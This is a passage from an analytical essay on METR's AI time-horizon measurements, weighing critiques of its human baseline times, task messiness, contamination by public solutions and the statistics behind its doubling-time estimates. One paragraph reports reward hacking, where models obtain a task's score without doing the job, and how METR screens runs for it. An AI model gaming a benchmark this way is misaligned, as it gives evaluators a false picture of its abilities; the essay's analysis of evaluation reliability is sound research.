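METR's use of the geometric mean also shortens the human times. In his note for METR, Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher. METR chose the geometric mean partly because it predicts the models' success better. It is a good measure of how long a typical successful person takes, but an employer paying for many such jobs would care more about the ordinary average, since the slow workers have to be paid too.

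The human time for the seven RE-Bench tasks is fixed at eight hours, so any error in the human baseline affects the score a model has to reach. METR let people use AI tools on these tasks and notes that this may have raised the human scores, which would make the threshold for models too high.

### Tasks that nobody finished

The 21 estimated times are easier to criticize than the measured ones. METR based the estimates on similar tasks and on quality-assurance runs, in which someone tries a task to check that it works, without the strict conditions of a baseline.

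The HCAST contributor had to recruit and manage the tester for their own task, and METR paid both of them more if the tester reported more hours. No baseliner ever completed the task, so those reported hours were METR's main source for its estimate of how long the task takes a human. The contributor was honest and trusted the tester, but was uneasy about the incentive. Unlike the payment scheme Witkin describes, this one had no bonus for speed to counter the incentive to report long times. METR's figures for the task also look wrong, because it lists 18 hours for the easy version and 10 for the hard one.

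One contributor's experience doesn't show that the other estimates are too high. A task that no baseliner completed may well be very long, and METR could have corrected for exaggeration. When the contributor repeated the analysis without the estimated tasks, the forecast barely changed, possibly because the models of the time failed nearly all of those tasks. The contributor warned that this might not hold for better models.

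By March 2026 the warning had become more relevant. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote that one reason not to take the latest horizons literally was that the human times for many long tasks were guesses. Measuring more of those times would have been expensive. One of the paper's researchers told the HCAST contributor that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on baselining.

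### Which way the times are wrong

Some of these biases have been the subject of measurement, while others follow only from how METR ran the study:

| Source of error | Effect on human times | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading instructions | Longer, mainly on short tasks | Measured roughly, in 50 recordings |
| Unfamiliar code | Longer, mainly on short jobs | Measured on a handful of issues |
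| Work outside a person's specialty | Longer | Inferred |
| Hourly pay and bonuses | Longer if work is scarce, shorter if people quit early | Inferred |
| Leaving out failures | Shorter, mainly on long tasks | Measured from METR's records |
| Geometric means | Shorter than ordinary averages | Measured from METR's records |
| Estimated times | Unknown, with an incentive to exaggerate in at least one case | Inferred |

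Whether METR's times are too long or too short overall depends on whom they are meant to describe. Witkin and METR both believe they are too long for an expert who already knows the work, and this is almost certainly right. For short jobs in an existing codebase, they may be more than ten times too long. For long, self-contained tasks, the size of the gap is unknown, and Witkin's comparison of five hours with one is an illustration, not a measurement.

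METR's times are more likely to be too short for a competent newcomer, at least on the longer tasks that people attempted. On those tasks, leaving out failed attempts shortens the times much more than reading the instructions lengthens them. Witkin's near-certainty that METR inflated its baselines is justified only if they are compared with an expert's times.

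## Whether the tasks were realistic and unseen

A time horizon depends on both which tasks a model passes and how long people take to do them. Witkin argues that the models passed METR's tasks too easily, because the tasks were cleaner than real work and the models may have seen some of them in training. METR admits the first point and disclosed most of the facts behind the second, so the dispute is about how much each point matters.

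### Five differences from real work

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR lists five ways in which its tasks systematically differ from real ones. A program scores every task, so answers must follow a fixed format and solvers seldom need to make value judgments. No task involves working or competing with other agents. Few tasks require the solver to use a limited resource carefully. A single mistake rarely has serious consequences, whereas in chess, METR's comparison, one blunder can lose the game. The environment usually changes only when the solver acts.

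Witkin calls the tasks contrived. That description fits the multiple-choice SWAA questions better than it fits the HCAST tasks. One nine-minute HCAST task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster on graphics chips. Somebody might well pay for either job. They are unusual because the solver gets everything needed at the start and a program can check the answer at the end.

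### The messiness score

To gauge the effect of such differences, METR had two contractors and a researcher score each task's messiness, with one point for each of the 16 features it had. In one task, symbolic regression, the solver has to guess a hidden mathematical function, and every probe of the function counts against the solver. METR named it as one of the hardest tasks for its length, because models struggle without clear feedback. The last column below shows how METR's definitions might apply to this short description, and is not METR's own scoring.

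| Feature | When a task gets the point | Symbolic regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-life source | It is a whole real job, or stands for one, and nobody has simplified it | No |
| Limited resource | Success depends on rationing something the solver can't replenish | Yes |
| Hard to reset | The solver can't easily get back to the starting state | Yes |
| Irreversible mistakes | A weaker professional could easily do lasting damage to the score early on | Perhaps |
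| Changing environment | Things change even if the solver does nothing | No |
| Unclear causes | The solver can't easily tell which effects are its own doing | No |
| Human scoring | A program can't do all of the scoring | No |
| Unstated purpose | An answer can fit the instructions and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this | No |
| Unclear scoring | The solver has to make choices without knowing what counts | No |
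| Opponents | Someone or something exploits weak play | No |
| No answer check | The solver has no ready way to test an answer | Yes |
| Real-time coordination | Several agents or processes need managing at once | No |
| Self-modification | The solver has to alter itself or build itself a tool | No |
| Self-improvement | The solver has to make itself better at many tasks | No |
| Information seeking | The solver has to find out things it couldn't know beforehand | Yes |
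| Novel situation | An unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty | Perhaps |

That makes four to six points, which is high for METR's suite. The average is 3.2 and no task has more than 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

For each extra point of messiness, the models' average success rate on HCAST tasks was about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the length of the task. For the invented model from the first section, which has a horizon of 64 minutes, doubling the length of a task near that horizon lowers the success rate by about 15 points, so one point of messiness has about the same effect as half a doubling. Going from a task of average messiness to one with a score of 8 would have the effect of about 2.6 doublings and reduce the horizon from 64 minutes to about 11. If horizons double every seven months, a graph for the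 messiest tasks would be about a year and a half behind METR's.

This is a rough calculation, and the penalty may be too large. METR concedes that it picked features that seemed to trouble models at the time, so the score is partly biased against those models and may predict less about models released much later. Length and messiness together also leave much of the models' performance unexplained. In one experiment, METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files meaningless names and removed a hint about where to look. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 improved from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the hint, it searched more widely.

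### Should the messy half have been the headline?

METR divided the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. In his Transformer essay, Witkin wanted the results on that half to be the headline, because he considers those tasks the most realistic.

Those models date from early 2025 or before. When the essay ran in January 2026, METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, about five times that of the best model in the original paper. The paper's split by messiness ends in May 2025, but there are later results for some single tasks. On one version of symbolic regression, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every time and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 83% of the time, according to METR. The solution to that version is public, though, which weakens the evidence.

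The 30% figure also mixes the effect of messiness with the effect of task length. METR's messier tasks tend to be longer, and very few of the short ones are messy, so a model that could do only short tasks would score badly on the messier half even if messiness made no difference. The penalty of 8 points per feature is a better measure because it takes length into account.

Realistic tasks aren't always messy. Writing comments in ten Python files was a real job at METR, and it has hardly any of the 16 messiness features. Even the messier half of the suite contains nothing close to as messy as writing a research paper. A success rate on this half would therefore have been a poor estimate of how models do at real software work, and it would eventually have topped out like any other benchmark score. Witkin would have had a stronger case if he had asked METR to publish a second time horizon for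 messy tasks alongside the first. METR should have mentioned the messiness penalty in its launch thread.

METR found that the two halves improved at roughly the same rate. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025, and METR saw no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. If messiness shortens a model's time horizon by a constant number of doublings, the line for messy tasks is lower than METR's but parallel to it, and METR's doubling time is right for both.

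Witkin leaves out this finding, which is the main evidence against him here, though it isn't very strong. The comparison on short tasks depends on the few short tasks that are messy, and it covers less than two and a half years, because models released before 2023 failed everything longer than a minute. Equal gains in percentage points can also hide somewhat different growth, since a rise from 10% to 50% adds 2.2 to the log-odds and a rise from 30% to 70% adds 1.7. Above all, METR had no tasks with a messiness score higher than 8. METR writes that its experiments do not rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

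### From exposure to inflation

METR disclosed that about 34% of all HCAST tasks, or 64 of them, have public solutions. It used only some of the HCAST tasks for its graph, so Witkin tried to find out how many of the 64 it had included. The graph draws on 46 families of HCAST tasks. Witkin identified 35 of them from METR's public code and looked up each family's contamination risk in the HCAST paper. Eleven consist of tasks with public solutions. In another ten, the task text is public but the solution is not. Together these make up 21 of the 35 families, or 60%, which is the basis for his figure of almost two-thirds.

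Witkin could not place eleven of the families, and families differ in size, so his count could easily have been wrong. The public share would be 46% if none of the missing families were public and 70% if all were. But METR's own labels support him. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* repeated the analysis on only the HCAST tasks METR had labelled "fully private", and one of METR's researchers replied that there were just 32. The graph uses 97 HCAST tasks, so 65 of them, or 67%, were public to some degree. Even the private label means only that METR knows of no leak. The contributor points out that they could have reused their own task elsewhere without METR knowing.

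These numbers measure the chance that a model saw a task, not how much its score rose as a result. A public solution can inflate a horizon only if it is in the model's training data, the model retains enough of it to use, and the model would otherwise have failed the task. Witkin says the first condition is almost certainly met, and he may be right, but he offers no evidence for the other two. Where only the text of a task is public, someone also has to supply the answer. METR had a separate label for tasks whose public solutions seemed especially easy to memorise, and those tasks would be a better place to look for inflation than the whole 60%.

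A proper test would compare the same model's results on public and private tasks of similar length and type. If the model does much better on the public ones, contamination is a likely reason. A stronger test would track this gap across successive models, since a model can't have seen a task written after its training ended. Testers could also change the details of a public task so that the memorised answer is wrong.

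METR ran a simple version of the first test in March 2026. It recalculated the horizons without the 34 TH1.1 tasks it counted as public: one SWAA question, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five remaining RE-Bench tasks. Most 50% horizons moved by no more than 5 to 10%, and some went up. The 80% horizons changed more, and many recent models did somewhat worse.

The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, whose 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. RE-Bench accounts for almost all of the drop. On four of these long research tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR thinks the scores are legitimate because the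 tasks involve optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at elsewhere. That is plausible, but leaving out RE-Bench removes a type of task as well as a set of public ones, so the test can't distinguish a real strength from a leak.

The test may also have counted some public tasks as private. METR had 32 fully private HCAST tasks in the original suite and added 73 HCAST tasks for TH1.1, which makes at most 105, yet it treated 129 as private. Either it had relabelled some tasks or it was using a looser definition of "private", perhaps one that excludes only tasks it had published itself. If the definition was looser, at least 24 of the 129 tasks had their text or a solution somewhere online.

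The contributor's analysis used the stricter label. In their first result, models could not do month-long tasks until 2039, largely because the analysis dropped the SWAA questions and with them every model before GPT-4. After METR's researchers objected, the contributor restored those questions, and the delay shrank to about half a year on the long-run trend and two years on the trend since GPT-4o. METR's version of this calculation gave a doubling time of roughly eight months instead of seven. The error bars are very wide because there are so few tasks. With only the 32 tasks and the recent models, METR's 80% interval for month-long tasks ran from early 2026 to mid-2047.

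### How contamination would bend the trend

Contamination would make growth look faster than it was, because later models may have seen more of the tasks. The contributor notes that some of the tasks date from around the time of GPT-4o, when the trend seems to steepen. GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every HCAST task, so they gained nothing from public solutions.

But contamination would have to be enormous to create the long-run trend. Suppose the true doubling time is fourteen months and leaks made it look like seven. Over the six years to March 2025, the measured horizon would have doubled about ten times and the true one about five, so leaks would have had to multiply the best model's horizon by about 35. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR measured at 59 minutes, would have had a true horizon of less than two minutes. Nothing in either test suggests an effect that large.

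Contamination could distort the recent trend more easily. The leading model's horizon rose from about one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to twelve hours with Claude Opus 4.6 about a year later, doubling about every three months. If Opus 4.6's horizon is measured on private tasks alone, the doubling time is four months. The effect of contamination is also limited, because once a model passes all the public tasks, any further gains have to come from the private ones.

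### Fourteen tasks

A laboratory can also improve its horizon without seeing any of METR's tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post of December 2025, points out that the best models' horizons passed through the range from one to four hours in 2025, where METR had only 14 tasks. The HCAST paper gives the topic of each of its tasks. Most of those in or near this range are either cybersecurity contests, in which the solver has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string, or machine-learning exercises.

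A company that wanted a longer horizon could therefore generate training examples on these topics or buy them from a data supplier. The post argues that companies also have commercial reasons to train on such work, and that OpenAI had openly said it was targeting these skills in its coding models. It does not accuse anyone of trying to influence METR's graph. But even without that intent, the training would raise the horizon faster than the models' general ability.

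With so few tasks, a weakness on one topic can affect the estimate as much as a strength. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training on hacking for safety reasons. If that guess is right, the figure reflected a company's policy as well as the model's ability to do long tasks. The case of Claude Opus 4.6 and RE-Bench, two months after the post, was a larger example of a few tasks changing the estimate.

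The post also claims that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's choice of a logistic curve, since one can recover much the same trend from each model's overall HCAST score and the distribution of task lengths, without knowing which tasks the model passed. A METR employee replied that a much cruder curve gives an exponential trend too. The employee attributed the trend to METR's tasks being spread fairly evenly over a logarithmic scale of lengths and the models' scores rising at a fairly steady rate. Another commenter added that a newly solved task keeps a model on the trend line only if the model comes out at the right time. The author came to agree that the logistic curve probably didn't matter, and guessed that the trend would have broken if models had made no progress for months. So the trend isn't a tautology, but the horizon depends so directly on the number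 of tasks solved that a laboratory that trains its models on a dozen well-chosen topics gets the same credit as one that makes them better at long tasks in general.

The long-run growth rate depends on more than those 14 tasks. One commenter pointed out that it covers six years, though another replied that the six-year trend is a poor guide to the future because the industry has changed so much in the last two. The apparent acceleration since 2024 depends much more on the 14 tasks. If luck with a few tasks had produced the fast trend, adding more would probably have slowed it. But when METR (2026) released the larger TH1.1 suite in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. All 73 of the new tasks also came from HCAST, however, so this result is little help in judging whether companies were training on the same kinds of work. METR explains the change by saying that the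 new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

### Training on whatever a program can grade

Kwa argues more broadly in his note for METR that companies can train on anything a program can grade. This applies even to tasks whose topics nobody knows. The companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to a high score. METR's tasks are therefore the kind of work that models practise most. Keeping the tasks secret would prevent a model from learning the answers, but not from practising on thousands of similar problems.

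This error differs from contamination. If a model passes a task because it has memorised the solution, METR's measurement is wrong even for that task. A model that passes because it has practised similar problems can do the task, and METR is right to count the success, but it is a mistake to take the result as a guide to work that no program can grade. Witkin conflates the two errors when he says that memorised solutions would leave no way to tell whether success reflects "genuine capability growth", since most of the growth could be genuine but still narrow.

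Practice of this kind can also teach a model to get the score without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for it with keyword searches and language models, and people then review the suspicious runs. In TH1.1, METR revised or removed some tasks because they were easy to cheat on, had confusing instructions, or had scoring errors. Any cheating the reviewers missed would raise the horizons, and steepen the trend if newer models are better at finding loopholes.

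Training on gradable tasks can hardly explain the whole trend since 2019, since companies began doing it on a large scale only around 2024, but it could well explain why growth sped up after that. METR's paper considers this possibility and leaves open whether the gains would continue or were a one-time boost from easy improvements. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the release of TH1.1, argues that the boost was temporary. It estimates that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling about every three and a half months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it so quickly.

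If Kwa is right, the gap between clean and messy work should also have widened since 2024, and the lines that METR found to be parallel up to May 2025 might have diverged since. METR's early data come from too near the start of this kind of training to show whether that happened. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were still weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update in November 2026. That fits Kwa's argument, but it shows the gap at only one date. To find out whether the gap has grown, METR would have to give the same messy tasks to models from before and after 2024.

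## Whether wrong human times change the growth rate

If every task length on the graph were three times too long, the slope would still be right. The slope is wrong only if the proportional error differs between short and long tasks. Witkin believes it is larger on long ones.

### The same error on every task

Suppose every human time is too long by a factor c, so that a task METR records as t minutes really takes t/c. The models pass and fail the same tasks as before, and only the lengths attached to the tasks change. Each model's success curve keeps its shape but moves towards shorter tasks, and its horizon shrinks by the factor c. On the logarithmic scale of METR's graph:

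log₂(true horizon) = log₂(measured horizon) − log₂(c)

METR would have to subtract the same amount, log₂(c), for every model. This would lower the whole line without changing its slope, which gives the doubling time.

A constant error does change forecast dates, because models reach any given horizon log₂(c) doublings later than METR's graph implies. If c is between 5 and 18, the range METR found when it compared its own engineers with contractors, the delay is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. That is 16 to 29 months at seven months per doubling, but 8 to 15 months at 3.6 months per doubling, the recent doubling time in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues.

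Adding the same number of minutes to every task is a different kind of error. Five minutes spent on instructions doubles the length of a five-minute task but adds about 2% to a four-hour one. If METR's errors were mostly of this kind, it would have overstated the horizons of weaker models by a larger percentage than those of stronger ones, and horizons would have grown faster than it reported.

### An error that grows with length

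Witkin's argument in Transformer suggests the opposite. If specialists would save proportionally more time on long tasks than on very short ones, METR has overstated the length of long tasks the most, which would exaggerate the growth rate.

The simplest version of this error grows as a power of task length, so that c = k · t^g, where k and g are constants. The true time is then t^(1 − g)/k, and the horizons follow:

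log₂(true horizon) = (1 − g) · log₂(measured horizon) − log₂(k)

This multiplies the slope by (1 − g) and so divides the doubling time by the same factor. If g is 0.5, a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months, although the points still form a straight line.

An error that steep is implausible. GPT-2's measured horizon is two seconds and Claude Opus 4.5's is 4 hours 49 minutes, about 8,700 times as long. If g were 0.5, METR's error would have to grow 93-fold over that range. If METR timed the two-second questions correctly, tasks it recorded at almost five hours would actually take about three minutes.

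A smaller error could still change the growth rate if it affected only the newest model. The measured horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 and about five minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. From GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it doubled 13.1 times in 81 months. If the two older horizons stay the same, dividing the newest by 5, the lowest ratio in METR's comparison, removes 2.3 of those doublings. Dividing it by 18, the highest ratio, removes 4.2.

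| Period | Doubling time as measured | Newest horizon divided by 5 | Newest horizon divided by 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since GPT-2 | 6.2 months | 7.5 months | 9.1 months |
| Since GPT-4 | 5.5 months | 9.1 months | 19 months |

Even after the larger correction, horizons since 2019 still double in well under a year. This supports the argument in Kwa's January note for METR that wrong human times have little effect on the long-run doubling time because task lengths span such an enormous range. The argument is much weaker for the period since GPT-4, when the measured horizon grew only 58-fold, because an 18-fold error confined to the newest model would account for most of that growth.

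These figures depend on three horizons, all of them uncertain. Kwa thinks GPT-2's horizon could be from half a second to three seconds, which would put the measured long-run doubling time between 5.4 and 6.5 months. METR's paper shows GPT-4's horizon only as a point on the graph. If it was four minutes instead of five, the 19 months in the table would be 16, and if it was six minutes, they would be almost 23. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 by itself allows a doubling time since GPT-4 of between 4 and 7 months. METR's own trend line uses all the leading models, so it is less sensitive to any one of them.

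### Why the table is an extreme case

The lower row of the table is right only if METR inflated the times for tasks of several hours by a factor of 5 or 18 and did not inflate the times for five-minute tasks. But METR's recordings are evidence that reading instructions and working out how to submit inflated the times for short tasks too. If half of GPT-4's five minutes was such overhead, its horizon was two and a half minutes. The doubling time since GPT-4 then falls from 9.1 months to 7.1 with the factor of 5, and from 19 months to 12 with the factor of 18. If METR inflated both models' horizons by the same factor, the doubling time returns to 5.5 months.

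The ratios of 5 to 18 don't come from long tasks either. Applying 18 to a five-hour task extrapolates from much shorter work in a codebase that the faster group already knew.

The upper row more reasonably leaves GPT-2's horizon unchanged. Unlike the SWAA times, the times for longer tasks include the general instructions, so METR probably did inflate the longer tasks relative to the very shortest, as Witkin suspects. This would have made growth look too fast between 2019 and 2023, when the leading models went from tasks of seconds to tasks of minutes, but not afterwards.

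In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR also calculates a trend for 2023 to 2025 without the SWAA questions, and finds a doubling time of 172 days, compared with 207 days for all the tasks since 2019. If the change of timing method had produced much of the growth, removing the SWAA questions should have slowed the trend. The comparison isn't decisive, because progress may have accelerated after 2023 and the difference is within the margin of error.

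In another test relevant to Witkin's claim, METR took the tasks with at least two baselines and replaced the average time with the fastest one, then did a separate run with the slowest. It describes its results as largely robust to these changes. If faster workers shortened the long tasks much more than the short ones, using only the fastest times should have lengthened the doubling time. But the fastest of two or three contractors may still be far slower than a specialist, so the test covers only part of the gap that worries Witkin.

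### A real case

In one of METR's own analyses, errors that varied with task length roughly halved the doubling time. METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from public software projects, using the time estimates that come with the issues instead of its own timings. For 2024 models, horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks.

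The two sets of horizons differ most for the weaker models:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

METR suspects that the time estimates are the reason the doubling time is only 70 days. Its contractors took about eight times as long as estimated on the easiest issues, but only 10% longer than estimated on harder ones. Between those two groups of issues, the estimated time rises 31-fold (4.9 doublings), while the contractors' time rises only fourfold (2 doublings). Using the contractors' times would therefore lengthen the doubling time to roughly 170 days, not far from the 143 days on METR's own tasks. METR has timings for only six issues, so the near-match could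 be a coincidence.

Witkin is therefore right that errors of this kind can change a growth rate by a factor of two. But the estimates for SWE-bench Verified are closer to the time an informed engineer would take, which is the standard he prefers, and by that standard the models improved faster, which weakens his critique.

*Interpreting the METR time horizons post* raises the same difficulty. Its author wanted to discount METR's task lengths heavily because insiders are much faster than contractors, but accepted in a later reply that the discount might make the doubling times look more impressive. Two tasks that take newcomers 10 and 20 minutes might differ by more than a factor of two for people who know the code, since newcomers spend much of both periods learning it. A model that moved from the easier task to the harder one would then have made more progress in insiders' time than in newcomers'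 time. The author could also imagine a different result.

This result may not apply to HCAST, whose tasks require little knowledge of an existing project. On those tasks, a specialist's advantage would come mostly from knowing the right technique, which could well save a larger share of the time on a long task than on a short one.

### What the error bars cover

METR draws 10,000 bootstrap samples. For each one, it picks as many task families as it started with, at random and allowing repeats. It does the same with the tasks in each chosen family and then with the models' runs on each task, and refits the curves and the trend line. The middle 95% of the resulting doubling times runs from 166 to 240 days.

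Each task keeps the same human time in every draw, as Witkin complains, but the procedure still captures more of the timing error than he acknowledges. Suppose METR recorded six hours for a task that should take two. The mistake affects only the draws that include that task, so it adds to the spread of the results. The same is true of other errors that are unrelated from one task family to the next. An error that all the tasks share, or one that grows steadily with task length, doesn't widen the interval because it is present in every draw.

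Witkin also objects to the intervals because the same people timed several tasks. An analyst can allow for this by resampling people rather than individual times, or by fitting a model in which each recorded time depends on the task's length, the person's usual speed and chance.

Such dependence also has a limited effect. It multiplies the variance of a simple average of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's errors on different tasks. METR's baseliners made about four attempts each. If ρ were 0.5, the interval would be about 1.6 times as wide as for independent attempts. It would be at most about twice as wide, which would happen if each person were slow or fast by the same proportion on every task.

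Bias in the sample is a harder problem. If METR timed a thousand more people from the same professional network, the interval would become very narrow, but it would still describe only people from that network. An analyst can only assume a size for the bias and work out the consequences.

### When random errors stop cancelling

METR tested the effect of random timing errors separately. It multiplied every human time by a random factor, based on how much its baseliners' times varied, and recalculated the date at which the horizon would reach a working month. It repeated this 10,000 times, and Kwa reported that the noise had "minimal impact". This is expected, because some tasks became longer and others shorter, so the errors largely cancelled. The test can't resolve Witkin's critique, because METR made the errors independent of task length.

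Random errors don't cancel as well at the upper end of the scale. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) estimates that 80% of individual baselines are within about three times a task's true length in either direction, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within about four times. When errors are this large, some tasks are among those with the longest recorded times only because METR overestimated them. A model that passes those tasks gets credit for doing longer work than it did. So errors that are random for each task bias the strongest models' results in the direction Witkin predicts.

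METR estimated the size of this bias using simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX). It added more noise to the human times at several levels, with 200 noisy copies of the data for each level, and observed how the horizons changed. It then extended the pattern backwards to estimate the horizons without noise. The correction lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, but made no substantial difference for models before Claude Opus 4.5.

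METR warns against relying on the exact figure. When it added about as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. METR can't rule out a correction anywhere from zero to 60%. In a simpler check, it counted every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours, which lowered the recent horizons by 10 to 15%. Some were still above eight hours, so a few tasks with wildly exaggerated times can't be the main explanation for them. This check doesn't correct errors in shorter tasks, such as a two-hour task recorded as six.

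A 36% cut would have little effect on the long-run trend. Between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the doubling time would rise from about 5.8 months to 6.1. Over the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, it would rise from about 3.2 months to 3.9, still far shorter than the doubling time for the trend since 2019. Kwa's "minimal impact" was a fair description of the 2025 paper, whose models were mostly well below the top of the scale, but it is less accurate for later models.

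### Long tasks that nobody timed

Most of METR's longer tasks have only estimated times, and Tom Cunningham warns of a consistent error in them. Such an error would be worse than noise and could create or hide an acceleration. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, the measured horizon rose from 59 minutes to 289, doubling about every 3.9 months. If METR's long tasks are really half as long as it thinks, and this halves the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 without affecting the earlier model, the doubling time becomes 7 months and the acceleration disappears. If the long tasks are really twice as long, the doubling time becomes 2.7 months. The same errors would change the doubling time since GPT-2 much less, from 6.2 months to 6.7 or 5.8.

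METR relied more on estimated human times after it enlarged its task suite. In TH1.0, 21 of the 104 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, or about a fifth, had estimated times. TH1.1 has 162 tasks from these two sets. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 96 of them with human baselines, which leaves about two-fifths with estimates. So many tasks need estimates because only 110 of HCAST's 189 tasks ever had a successful baseline.

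METR's estimates may also be less accurate than its figure suggests. METR calculated that figure by comparing estimates with measured times, which it could do only for tasks that somebody had finished. Tasks that nobody finished are probably harder to estimate, and their estimates may be wrong in a consistent direction. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) examined whether an AI becomes more likely to fail as it gets further into a task, and found that in TH1.1 the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

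Forecasts would remain uncertain even with better timings. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different growth trends to the TH1.1 data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their predictions diverged sharply. Even a forecaster who is confident about how fast horizons have grown since 2019 can therefore have little basis for choosing between steady and accelerating growth from here.

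### The November 2026 reanalysis

On 29 November 2026, ten months after Witkin's essay in Transformer, ErnestScribbler published the most direct test of whether uncertain human times undermine the growth rate. He or she repeated METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. The new version allowed for the small number of successful attempts on many tasks, the failed attempts that METR had left out, and the rough estimates used where nobody had succeeded. It included the resulting uncertainty in the horizons and the doubling time. The code is public, and the author discloses that AI wrote practically all of it.

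The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so a seven-month doubling time would stay between about 6.3 and 7.7 months.

Adding the uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider, a smaller effect than Witkin expected. If that widening applies on a logarithmic scale, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 would grow from roughly 2–20 hours to roughly 1.5–24 hours. METR's intervals were already very wide, mainly because it had so few long tasks, and they reflected some of the timing error.

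ErnestScribbler also tried a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times on the same task. It moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, enough to shift a forecast by about eight months at a seven-month doubling time. This is a useful measure of how uncertain the horizons are. But if the error is the same at every task length, it can't affect the slope, so the fact that the doubling time stayed stable here is no evidence against Witkin.

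Including the failed attempts is a better test, because people failed more often on long tasks. METR's paper says that leaving them out may lead METR to underestimate the pace of improvement. In the reanalysis, including them raised the horizons by 28 to 47% and made the estimated growth slightly faster. Even if the oldest model's horizon rose by 28% and the newest model's by 47%, this would add only a fifth of a doubling to the 13 doublings between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

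METR may have given the harder tasks to its stronger baseliners. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and correcting them would raise the estimated growth rate. If the people who timed tasks of several hours were twice as fast as those who timed tasks of a few minutes, the estimated doubling time since GPT-4 would fall from 5.5 months to 4.7. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data needed to do so.

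Those data would show whether METR matched people to tasks unevenly, but they might reveal little about how specialists compare with everyone else. To find that out, METR would have to pay specialists to repeat a sample of its short and long tasks. If the specialists were twice as fast as the original baseliners on ten-minute tasks and five times as fast on five-hour tasks, a seven-month doubling time over that range would become about nine and a half months. If they were five times as fast on both, the doubling time would still be seven months.

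## Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

Even with perfect timings, METR's graph would show AI progress only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Critics raised this problem before Witkin wrote his essay, and several statisticians have since examined it using METR's data.

### Equal times, unequal difficulty

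In their 2025 post, Marcus and Davis object that human time depends on many things besides how hard a task is for a machine. Counting the words in a long passage takes people a long time. A standard Unix program has done it almost flawlessly for decades, yet early versions of GPT could fail on a dozen words. Marcus and Davis think one could assemble two sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would score 50% on each. They therefore call GPT-4's four-minute horizon "completely arbitrary".

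Word counting isn't the best example, because METR's baseliners work in the same computing environment as the models. They could run the Unix program too, so counting the words in a long passage would no longer be a long task. Still, a different reasonable choice of tasks could have given GPT-4 a different horizon, and METR agrees that a horizon is always relative to a particular set of tasks.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a forum post from 2025, extends the objection to difficulty in general. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Shovelling a canal across Mexico and persuading Vladimir Putin to end a war are hard in different ways, and the author doubts that time is a common unit for both. The author also can't think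 of a meaningful sense in which Isaac Newton's unusual productivity came from a long time horizon.

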